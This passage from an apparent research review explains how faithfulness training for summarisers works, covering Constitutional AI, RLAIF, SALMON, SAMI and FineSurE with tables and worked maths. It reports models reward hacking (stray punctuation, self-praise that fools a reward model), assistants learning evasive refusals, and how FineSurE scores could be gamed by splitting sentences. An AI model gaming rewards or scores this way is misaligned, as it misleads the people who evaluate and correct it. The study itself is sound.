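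To measure how much of a summariser's gain in faithfulness comes from copying, one can compare it with summarisers that copy to the same extent but were trained with no reward for faithfulness. Suppose that, among these ordinary summarisers, 40% of summaries are supported when 70% of their words come from the source, and 60% are supported when 80% do. A new method then takes a model from 40% supported at 70% copying to 62% supported at 80% copying. Copying alone would have produced 20 of those 22 points, so the method has improved faithfulness by only two points beyond the effect of copying. A stronger check would repeat the comparison with several measures of copying, since a model can borrow many single words or a few long passages.

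XSum results for smaller models allow a rough version of this comparison. CLIFF and FactPegasus are earlier systems designed to improve faithfulness through other kinds of training.

| System | Entailed (%) | Q² | Words also in the article (%) | Density of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5-Base | 52.4 | 36.2 | 71.8 | 0.87 |
| CLIFF | 68.2 | 45.7 | 73.4 | 1.21 |
| FactPegasus | 62.0 | 42.7 | 78.3 | 1.42 |
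| T5-Base with entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 79.9 | 46.7 | 76.1 | 1.06 |

FactPegasus copied more than the entailment-trained model by both measures and was less faithful by both scores, so copying cannot explain the difference in faithfulness. The comparison with CLIFF is less clear. CLIFF copied longer passages but shared fewer single words with the article, and its Q² score was only one point lower. Its entailment score was much lower, but this is weak evidence because the model that computed the score also supplied the reward. Human ratings are better evidence. Raters judged 38.3% of summaries from the same small T5, trained with $\alpha = 0.2$, to be supported by the article, compared with 28.3% of CLIFF's.

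In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the accuracy gain largely disappeared once the model stopped copying whole sentences. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order. For the smaller model, this share rose from 49.0% after supervised training to 53.3% after human feedback, so copying may have contributed to its better accuracy scores. For the larger model, it fell from 48.9% to 46.0%, while raters' accuracy scores still rose.

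## Language models replace the raters, 2022–2023

The people who judged summaries for OpenAI were expensive, and raters in later studies missed some invented details. The entailment model that Roit and colleagues used needed no raters, but it could apply only the one standard it had learned. A large language model can apply a standard written in plain words, so a developer can change the standard just by rewriting the instructions. Anthropic tried this on chat assistants in 2022. A year later, researchers at Google applied half of the method to summaries and compared the results with those from human feedback.

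### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They wrote short principles in ordinary language, called the set a constitution, and had language models apply it in two stages, without collecting any human labels on harm.

The first stage, critique and revision, started with an assistant that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with almost any request. The researchers gave it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told it to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer without that content. Each prompt went through four rounds of this, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. There were 182,831 prompts, about a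 quarter written by people and the rest by a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. With the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Later rounds of revision kept raising the harmlessness score from a reward model trained on human judgments, but the helpfulness score fell.

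In the second stage, a language model took over the rater's job. The fine-tuned assistant wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers then gave a separate feedback model the conversation, one principle and the two responses, labelled A and B, and prompted it to answer with a letter. One principle asked for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two letters as the label. They again drew one of 16 principles at random for each pair, and found that this gave a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout. They trained the reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as is done with human feedback.

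Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it chose an option. The reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. Part of the improvement was that the new assistants were almost never evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge awkward questions because its raters rewarded evasive answers, which were harmless but not much use. OpenAI's raters had made a similar mistake in 2019 by rewarding copied sentences, which were faithful but also not much use. The new assistants' lack of evasion helped them in this test because the crowdworkers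 had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Too much training brought back another familiar fault, as the assistants began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

All of these tests measured helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation. The main text of the paper has no figures on summaries, so it gives no direct evidence about hallucination. Bai and colleagues expected the method to work for other qualities, such as tone and writing style. A critique request for the library example is easy to write: "identify any statement that the article does not support". Studies from 2024 and 2025 train summarisers on this kind of criticism.

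The harmlessness results may not carry over to summarisation. A reader can usually recognise a harmful answer on its own, but has to check the source to spot an unsupported claim. Poor critiques also do less damage when the aim is harmlessness, because even a vague complaint can prompt a more cautious answer. A poor critique of a summary could lead the model to delete a supported fact and keep the unsupported "to save money".

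### A language model rates Reddit summaries

In *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) applied the second stage of Bai and colleagues' method to summarisation and left out critique and revision. Because they used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, they could train one summariser on the human labels and another on a language model's labels for the same pairs, then ask people which summaries were better. Bai and colleagues had mixed the two kinds of label and not run that comparison for summaries.

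The labeller was the large version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, with no special training for the job. The summariser was the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS. Much of the appeal was the lower cost. The researchers estimated that, at the prices of the time, labelling one pair would cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human annotation service, excluding the cost of training the annotators.

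They wrote two sets of instructions. The short one told the labeller that it was an expert summary rater and asked which of two summaries was better. The detailed one followed OpenAI's instructions to its human raters and defined four qualities:

- Coherence, or whether the summary is easy to understand by itself.
- Accuracy, which requires that a summary "doesn't say things that aren't in the article", doesn't mix up people and isn't misleading.
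- Coverage, or whether it includes the information needed to understand the situation in the post.
- Overall quality, which takes in the other three and anything else that seems important.

The accuracy criterion is a written faithfulness principle that covers both extrinsic errors (things that aren't in the article) and intrinsic ones (mixing up people who are). As in OpenAI's guidelines, it is only one consideration in an overall verdict, so the labeller could follow the instructions and still choose Summary B in the library example.

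Later projects also gave the labeller a human rater's guidelines, with variations. *RLTHF* (2025) gives its AI rater the six qualities from OpenAI's longer list, including concision, which Lee and colleagues' version does not list separately. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) has the model judge each quality separately before it recommends one summary overall.

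### From a verdict to a soft label

After the instructions, the prompt contains the post, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers read the labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.14, the first summary gets 0.56/0.70, or 0.8.

The order of the summaries affects this number. Lee and colleagues showed the labeller every pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times, which meant it had picked a different summary each time.

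| Labeller | Chose the same position both times (%) | Agreed with human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18 | 78.0 |
| PaLM 2 S | 21 | 73.8 |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56 | 62.7 |

When the large model kept choosing the same position, it was nearly always the first, while the two smaller models favoured the second. Order bias persisted after PaLM 2, and *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes AI feedback methods as easily influenced by it.

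Lee and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging the two answers. Suppose the labeller gives Summary A of the library story 0.8 when A comes first, but only 0.3 when B comes first. The label for A is then

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.55.$$

When the labeller chose the first position in both orders, averaging the two results gave a label close to 50/50. This kept the bias from misleading the summariser in training, but the label still didn't show which summary was better. With PaLM 2 XS, this happened for more than half of all pairs.

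A label such as 0.55 is called a soft label, and the reward model needs a slightly different loss to learn from it. With $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_A) - r_\phi(x,y_B)$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

When $p = 1$, this is the same loss that Stiennon and colleagues used, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. When $p = 0.55$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.55$. For a label of 0.9, the lowest point is at a gap of 2.20. The reward model therefore learns to separate the two summaries only as far as the labeller's confidence justifies. Bai and colleagues' limit of 40% to 60% has the same effect, but more crudely, by keeping the target gap at or below 0.41.

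### What the written guidance added

To compare prompts, Lee and colleagues took 2,851 pairs of summaries on which the human raters had been fairly confident and measured how often the labeller agreed with them. With some prompts, they requested a verdict straight away. With others, they first told the labeller to consider the four qualities and explain which summary was better, then added its explanation to the prompt before requesting the verdict.

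| Instructions | Verdict only (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 78.0 |

By itself, the detailed guidance raised agreement by 1.3 points, or about 37 of the 2,851 pairs. When the labeller reasoned first, the guidance added only 0.5 points, or about 14 pairs. The request for reasoning already lists coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so defining them may have added little. These effects are small, and each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two prompts is somewhat more reliable because the labeller judged the same pairs with both.

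Detailed guidance had an even smaller and less consistent effect in two tests on chat responses. Agreement on which response was more helpful fell from 67.8% to 67.6%, while agreement on which was more harmful rose from 69.4% to 70.1%. Lee and colleagues suggested that detailed guidance helps more with summaries because judging them is more complicated.

Other attempts to help the labeller lowered agreement. Adding one or two worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered it by about a point, and adding eight lowered it to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement, to as little as 72.8% when the sampling was most random. The labeller's size mattered far more, as the gap in agreement between PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L is about eight times the gap between the worst and best cells in the table above.

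Lee and colleagues compared their labeller's 78.0% agreement with human labels to the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found among people. The result is respectable, although pairs with a confident human verdict are presumably easier to get right. It also doesn't show how well the labeller spots unsupported claims, because the human labels record overall preferences. A labeller that noticed every such claim and always chose the other summary might well have scored lower.

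The guidance appears more useful when the finished summarisers are tested. The researchers trained one summariser on labels from the short prompt without reasoning, and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second summariser's output 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The design doesn't show how much of this came from the guidance and how much from the reasoning. The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels chose correctly on 77.9% of held-out human comparisons, against 74.2% for the other, yet it produced the weaker summariser. Agreement with human labels is evidently an unreliable way to predict how well a summariser trained on a labeller's output will perform.

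### Human and AI feedback compared

For the main comparison, the labeller used the detailed prompt with reasoning to label the whole training set. The researchers trained the reward model on those labels, then used it to train the summariser with an algorithm simpler than PPO and a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. They repeated the process with the human labels to train a second summariser. Both summarisers learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers attributed this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without writing better summaries, and deleted the stray characters before anyone rated the results.

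Human evaluators ranked four summaries of each post, without ties: one from the summariser trained with AI feedback, one from the summariser trained with human feedback, one from the supervised model that both had started from, and the reference written by the post's author. Compared with the supervised model's summaries, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback summaries 71% of the time and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Between the AI-feedback and human-feedback summaries, they preferred each half the time. They preferred both kinds to the references about 80% of the time.

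Length accounts for much of the lead over the supervised model. The AI-feedback summaries averaged 164 characters and the human-feedback summaries 161, while the supervised model's averaged 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts an evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates at equal length. Against the supervised model, AI feedback's win rate fell from 71% to 59% and human feedback's from 73% to 61%, which removed more than half of each method's lead. AI feedback's win rate against human feedback fell from 50% to 47%. The researchers note that the adjustment is imperfect because it relies on the regression having captured how length influences preference.

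Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A reward model trained on both led to a win rate of 71% over the supervised model, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test, and the difference was again not significant. A language model with written instructions could therefore replace the human raters on this dataset, and people liked the resulting summaries as much.

### Scoring summaries directly

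A later version of the paper also tests a method with no comparisons and no reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model reads the post and one summary and is asked for a score from 1, meaning awful, to 10, meaning perfect. Since a single number would be crude, the researchers use the probability $P(i\mid x,y)$ that the model gives to each possible score $i$, and take the average:

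$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y).$$

They then rescale the result linearly so that a score of 1 becomes −1 and a score of 10 becomes 1. Suppose the model scores Summary A as 6 with probability 0.2, 7 with probability 0.5 and 8 with probability 0.3. The weighted average is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, so the reward is (7.1 − 5.5)/4.5 = 0.36.

Suppose the model scores Summary B higher for its extra detail, giving a probability of 0.3 to a score of 7, 0.5 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9. The average score is 7.9 and the reward is 0.53, which is 0.178 more than Summary A's. Training can magnify this small gap. Lee and colleagues' objective weights the reward by $1-\beta$ and the drift penalty by $\beta$, so if the two summaries start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.05$, ideal training makes B about $e^{19 \times 0.178}$, or 29, times as likely as A. A lead of 0.8 points in the average score would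 therefore be enough to teach the summariser to supply the council's motive.

The scoring prompt instructs the model to rate "the quality" of the summary but has no accuracy criterion, so nothing in it discourages this outcome. Even so, this variant did best with human evaluators. The researchers repeated their ordinary method with a labeller no larger than the summariser, so that the two methods differed only in where the reward came from.

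| Comparison | Win rate (%) | Adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over supervised model | 71 | 59 |
| Human feedback over supervised model | 73 | 61 |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50 | 47 |
| AI feedback with small labeller over supervised model | 68 | 59 |
| Direct scoring over supervised model | 74 | 65 |
| Direct scoring over AI feedback with small labeller | 60 | 56 |

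Lee and colleagues suggested that direct scoring did better because a reward model copies the labeller imperfectly and goes out of date as the summariser's output moves away from the summaries the reward model was trained on. Scoring each new summary with a language model avoids both problems, but takes more computation at every training step.

The small labeller's 68% is also surprising. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and its choice changed more than half the time when the two summaries were swapped. Yet people clearly preferred the summariser trained on its labels to the supervised one. Many weak labels can together provide a usable training signal if their errors don't all favour the same kind of summary. This helps general quality more than faithfulness, because a labeller that regularly favours plausible but unsupported detail will make the same mistake thousands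 of times.

The 74% is also not evidence for written principles, because it came from the vaguest prompt in the study. Moving from comparisons to scores may itself change what the model rewards. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of responses and found that ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and language models.

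### Whether AI feedback reduces hallucination

Lee and colleagues compared summaries from both methods and noticed that human feedback sometimes led to hallucinations where AI feedback did not. One post was by someone with anxiety whose parents would not let them use the family's medical insurance. The human-feedback summary added, with no basis in the post, that the writer was 20 years old. Another summary ended with the writer calling themselves lazy, and a third used "boring" where the AI-feedback version used "good". If this pattern held generally, replacing human raters with a language model would make summaries more faithful as well as reduce cost.

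The paper's examples also include errors in the AI-feedback summaries. Several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post's writer had not asked that, even implicitly. Lee and colleagues list these endings under fluency, but an added question is unsupported content, and it resembles the "What should I do?" that fooled OpenAI's smaller reward model in 2020. In another example, the writer had paid 5,000 kr for a computer and about 2,000 kr for a monitor bought elsewhere. The human-feedback summary gives both prices correctly. The AI-feedback summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, and the researchers print that figure in bold as one of the summary's important details.

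The labeller also misjudged accuracy in some of its explanations. One post, as printed in the paper, is about adopted kittens with an unnamed parasite. The first summary said that they had Giardia, which Lee and colleagues call a hallucination, while the second mentioned only a parasite. With its usual settings, the labeller called the first summary accurate and preferred it. When the researchers sampled a more random explanation, the labeller attributed the Giardia diagnosis to the second summary and counted it as better coverage. In another case, it marked a summary down for saying that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, which the summary had not said. These are isolated examples, chosen to illustrate other points, but they show that the labeller could reward unsupported additions even when given an accuracy criterion.

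To check their impression, Lee and colleagues had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which method had produced each summary. The differences were not significant. Assuming one verdict per pair and no ties, one method would have to win at least 44 of the 70 pairs to reach the usual threshold for significance. If readers found one method more accurate in 60% of pairs, a test this small would miss the difference about two times in three. The result neither supports the claim that AI feedback reduces hallucination nor shows that the two methods are equal. Lee and colleagues called for a more systematic analysis.

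No later study appears to have repeated the comparison for unsupported claims in summaries. The nearest evidence, from *HRLAIF* (2024), suggests the opposite. It tested AI feedback on open-ended requests and found that people preferred the responses of a model trained with basic AI feedback, even though the quality of those responses fell somewhat. The researchers attributed the decline to the AI raters' inability to check every detail of a response, and thought that even GPT-4 would only partly solve the problem. They recommended having the AI rater verify what it can, such as by running tests on generated code, before it states a preference.

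Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still cite the 2023 result in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation, though they warn that an AI judge can be biased and overconfident. That result measured overall preference. Later studies, such as *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024), use language models to judge summaries on several qualities separately, which makes it possible to see whether faithfulness itself has improved.

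## Training a model to follow whatever constitution it is given, 2023–2024

Lee and colleagues could change the standard for summaries by rewriting the labeller's prompt, but they then had to relabel the pairs and train a new summariser. From late 2023, other researchers made the principle an input to a trained model, so that changing the wording would need less retraining or none. They tried this first with the reward model and then with the model that writes the summaries.

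### A reward model that takes principles as input

In Constitutional AI, the principles influenced the labels but were not an input to the reward model. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that receives the principles along with the prompt and the response, so the same response can score well under one set of principles and badly under another.

A version of Llama 2 70B compared pairs of responses under one principle at a time. The researchers measured the strength of each preference by comparing the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the responses. They also wrote an opposite for each principle. Each training example for the reward model combined a pair of responses with a random selection of principles, some replaced by their opposites. The principle that produced the strongest preference between the two responses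 determined the label.

Suppose Summary A of the library story leads by 3 points on faithfulness, and Summary B leads by 1 point on completeness. The label favours A when both principles apply, but B when faithfulness is replaced by its opposite. The reward model therefore has to use the wording of the principles to predict the label. Under this rule, the largest difference decides every conflict between principles, whereas studies from 2024 onwards measure such conflicts directly.

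The main benefit was that the researchers could respond to reward hacking by writing a new rule. Their assistant had learned to praise its own answers. In a test that used a self-praising sentence to try to mislead the reward model, the model chose correctly only 17.3% of the time under principles about helpfulness. New principles, such as one against the assistant commenting on its own response, raised this to 89.8% without new preference data. A developer could presumably write a similar rule against the "What should I do?" that fooled OpenAI's smaller reward model.

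The results on honesty are less clear. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests answers against real-world facts, rose from 89% to 98% after reinforcement learning with a general set of principles. In a hand-picked example, the researchers asked for a concert review and had the reward model choose the best of 64 responses. It chose a review of a detailed, invented programme of Beethoven, Tchaikovsky and Dvořák when given helpfulness principles, but a plan for writing a review, starting with attending the concert, when given honesty principles. Sun and colleagues report that the finished assistant still sometimes hallucinated, and suggest giving the reward model fact-checking tools. They did not test faithfulness to a source document.

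Later work has continued to use reward models that take instructions. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a model to score and rank several responses by a principle supplied at the time of scoring, with the aim that it will also work with principles it has not seen before.

### One general principle or several specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested how specific a constitution's principles should be, using five unwanted traits in chat assistants, including a stated desire for power. One constitution had four principles for each trait, and the other had nine variations on doing what is best for humanity. The researchers trained a separate reward model on labels from each constitution, using the same questions and responses, so only the principles differed.

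At 175 billion parameters, the general constitution worked nearly as well as the specific one for some traits. It did worst on an assistant's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. It seemed to work for these traits only at the largest size. Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles still gave finer control.

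They did not test summaries, but the identity result suggests that summarisers could have a similar problem. A general principle works when it clearly applies to the case, and "write a good summary" has no obvious bearing on whether to guess at the council's motive. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) highlights their point that a model fills in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data. For a summariser, that data may include many news summaries with unsupported details.

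In a preliminary experiment, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models' scoring barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves. The principles helped significantly when the researchers kept only those that had led to correct scores, but this filtering requires knowing the correct answers.

### How SAMI works

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) removed both the judge and the reward model in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*. They assumed that a pretrained language model already weakly connects a principle with the behaviour it describes. Their method, SAMI, strengthens that connection using only the model's own output.

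First, a language model writes principles and their opposites. For summaries of Reddit posts, the main principles were to be concise and to be comprehensive. Their opposites were to write long summaries with unnecessary details and to omit important information. Each constitution combines one version of each principle, which gives four constitutions. For each post, the researchers draw two constitutions and have the model write a summary under each. They then calculate the probability of each summary under both constitutions, and train the model to make each summary most probable under the constitution used to write it.

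The aim is to increase the mutual information between constitutions and summaries, which measures how much a summary reveals about the constitution that produced it. This quantity is impractical to calculate directly, so SAMI raises a lower bound on it. For a post $x$ with $n$ constitutions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and a summary $y_j$ sampled under each $c_j$, the bound is

$$I(Y;C\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right].$$

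Each fraction is a summary's probability under its own constitution divided by its average probability under all $n$ constitutions. If the constitution makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If the summary is impossible under the other constitutions, the fraction is $n$, so the bound cannot exceed $\log n$. *ENIGMA* (2025), which borrows SAMI's approach to train reasoning models, also notes this limit.

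Suppose there are two constitutions, and a summary has a log-probability of −20 under its own and −21 under the other. The share that belongs to the right constitution is

$$\frac{e^{-20}}{e^{-20}+e^{-21}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

The summary contributes $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, out of a possible $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With two constitutions, this is the same logistic comparison that trained the reward models in earlier sections, where a judge chose between two summaries. The choice is now between two constitutions for a single summary, and the "correct" one is the constitution that was in the prompt when the model wrote the summary.

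SAMI also makes the comparison the other way round, by asking which of the sampled summaries is more probable under a given constitution. The full objective averages the two:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right].$$

With some invented log-probabilities for two summaries of similar length, the calculation looks like this.

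| | Summary written under "be concise" | Summary written under "be comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under "be concise" | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability under "be comprehensive" | −21 | −20.5 |

The right constitutions get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82 down the columns, and the right summaries get 0.88 and 0.62 across the rows. These probabilities contribute 0.38, 0.49, 0.57 and 0.22 nats, an average of 0.41. Training raises this average by increasing the two numbers on the diagonal relative to the others.

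The comparison between summaries assumes that they are equally probable overall, which is doubtful when one is much longer. Fränken and colleagues found that SAMI made chat responses longer, which they attributed to how this part of the objective normalises probabilities. In summaries of Reddit posts, an explicit principle of concision counteracted the increase in length.

### Preventing gibberish

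The objective rewards a model for making summaries distinguishable, regardless of their quality. A model could score well by adding a strange phrase to every summary under one constitution and a different phrase under the other. Fränken and colleagues found that training for too long, or without regularisation, could make the model forget what it had learned and produce gibberish.

They prevented this by training very little. The method ran for three rounds. Each round started again from the original model but used summaries written by the previous round's model. For the two smaller models, these rounds used 256, 512 and 768 examples, with two, four and six updates to the model's parameters. The researchers also considered a penalty on drift like the one in the reinforcement-learning objective, but it complicated the algorithm and did not help in early tests.

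### How well the summaries followed the principles

The main summarisation test used 250 posts from OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons. The researchers gave GPT-4 each post, the two principles and two summaries, and it chose the summary more aligned with the principles. They trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They tried principles written by Claude Opus, a strong Anthropic model at the time, and others written by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

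| Model trained with SAMI | Author of the principles | Win rate over its base model (%) | Win rate over instruction-tuned Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | 71 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70 | 44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | 63 | 65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62 | 68 |

With 250 posts, each figure has a standard error of about three points. All four models clearly beat their starting points, and the weaker author's principles worked about as well as the stronger author's. But SAMI-trained Mistral 7B was no better than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Mixtral did beat the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, although it was already slightly ahead before SAMI training.

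The base models were also easy to beat in some cases. In one published example, the original Mistral 7B repeated the same sentence about a worried boyfriend until the text cut off, while the trained model wrote an ordinary summary, which any judge would prefer whatever the principles.

A further experiment tested whether a model could follow principles it had not been trained on. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on 15 principles, including instructions to write like a pirate or use emojis, and held back five others. The trained model beat its base model 60% of the time on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. When it reasoned about the principles before summarising, these figures rose to 68% and 67%. The model had evidently learned something more general than 15 separate styles. However, the five new principles asked for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical or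 sarcastic summaries, and some of these are close to the humorous and sceptical styles in its training.

GPT-4 also gave a single verdict on each whole constitution, so a win does not show that the model followed every principle in it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained with Constitutional AI follows a specific principle.

### Why following a style does not show faithfulness

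In the main test, GPT-4 judged summaries on concision and comprehensiveness, and nobody counted unsupported claims. It could see the post, so it may have marked down some inventions, but it was not told to look for them. Of the 20 principles in the Llama experiment, the closest to a rule against hallucination was that summaries should be objective and accurately represent the post. Fränken and colleagues used this principle in training but report no separate result for it. Other principles probably encourage unsupported claims, such as the one that summaries should explore the "universal truths underlying the original post".

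The training objective does not fill this gap. Without the phrase "to save money", a summary's log-probability might be 1 higher under its own constitution than under the other. Adding the phrase lowers the log-probability by 3 under both constitutions, so the difference is still 1 and the summary's contribution is still 0.38 nats. Comparing constitutions therefore does not train the model to drop the phrase.

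Suppose the phrase lowers the log-probability by only 2 under "be comprehensive" but by 5 under "be concise", plausibly because a model that has to provide more detail is more likely to guess at a motive. If the summary was written under "be comprehensive", the gap grows to 4 and the contribution rises to 0.67 nats, almost the maximum. Training then makes the invented motive more likely, because it helps identify which constitution the summary was written under.

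A developer could instead use SAMI with "state only what the source supports" and its opposite. This might help a model that already invents less when told not to, since training would widen the difference. But SAMI treats every summary sampled under a constitution as a correct example of it. If the model invents a motive when told to be faithful, training makes that summary more probable under the faithfulness principle. This is less of a problem for concision, because a model can usually write something shorter when asked, whereas a model that hallucinates often does so despite its instructions. Correcting those errors requires a judge that checks the summary against the source, and SAMI was designed to work without a judge.

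No later test appears to have measured SAMI's effect on unsupported claims in summaries. The closest follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024), trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks that included OpenAI's summarisation data. The model's own responses did not provide enough signal, so Govande used responses from its instruction-tuned version. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar objective with numerical weights in place of written principles, but combined it with reward models and tested it on safety and general assistance.

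Govande then compared the resulting model with a DPO-trained model on MT-Bench, a general test of chat assistants. GPT-4 preferred SAMI's responses 57.5% of the time when judging by the principles. When it judged overall quality without seeing the principles, neither model had a meaningful advantage, with win rates between 49% and 51%. Govande also trained Mistral 7B on principles that included "think step by step" and tested it on school mathematics problems. SAMI raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary supervised training on the same kind of material.

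## Separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and concision, 2024

Hwanjun Song of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and his colleagues scored summaries separately for faithfulness, completeness and concision, instead of using a single verdict such as GPT-4's in the SAMI tests. In 2024 they published an automatic evaluator (FineSurE), a benchmark of human judgments (UniSumEval) and a training set (FeedSum), all using the same definitions of the three qualities.

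### How FineSurE scores a summary

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) divides the judge's work into two checks. In the first, a language model compares each sentence of the summary with the source, assigns it one of nine categories and gives a short reason. Seven categories are specific errors, such as naming the wrong person, giving the wrong time or place, or adding information not in the document. The other two are "other error" and "no error".

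The second check compares the summary with a list of key facts, each a short sentence about at most two or three people, places or things. For each fact, the model marks whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. Ideally, people write the list, but a language model can also extract it from a reference summary.

Let $S$ be the summary's sentences, $S_{\text{ok}}$ those marked "no error", and $K$ the key facts. The three scores are

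$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{|S_{\text{ok}}|}{|S|},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\text{key facts found in the summary}}{|K|},\qquad \text{concision}=\frac{\text{sentences containing a key fact}}{|S|}.$$

Both library summaries are a single sentence, so their scores are easy to work out.

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Concision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 83% |
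| Summary B | 0 of 1 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 58% |

Summary B is a single sentence, so the unsupported phrase "to save money" reduces its faithfulness score to zero. The phrase doesn't lower its concision score, because the second check doesn't use the source and passes any sentence that contains a key fact. If B put the staff offers in a second sentence, its faithfulness would rise to 50% and its average to 75%, although it would make the same claims. A summariser trained on these scores could therefore raise them by keeping its guesses in one long sentence and spreading the supported facts over several short ones.

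### How closely the scores match human judgment

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FineSurE separated faithful from unfaithful sentences in news summaries with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of sentence) of 86.4%. With Llama 3 70B, an open model that was later used to produce the FeedSum scores, it reached 92.0%. Both models were much worse at identifying the type of error, with average accuracies of 42.2% and 49.4%.

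Scoring sentence by sentence did not improve GPT-4's faithfulness scores for whole summaries. Their correlation with human scores was 0.833, compared with 0.841 for G-Eval, which prompts the same model for a rating. The list of key facts helped more. FineSurE's correlations were 0.688 for completeness and 0.505 for concision, while G-Eval's closest equivalents, coherence and relevance, both reached 0.314. When a language model extracted the key facts, FineSurE's correlations fell to 0.571 and 0.438.

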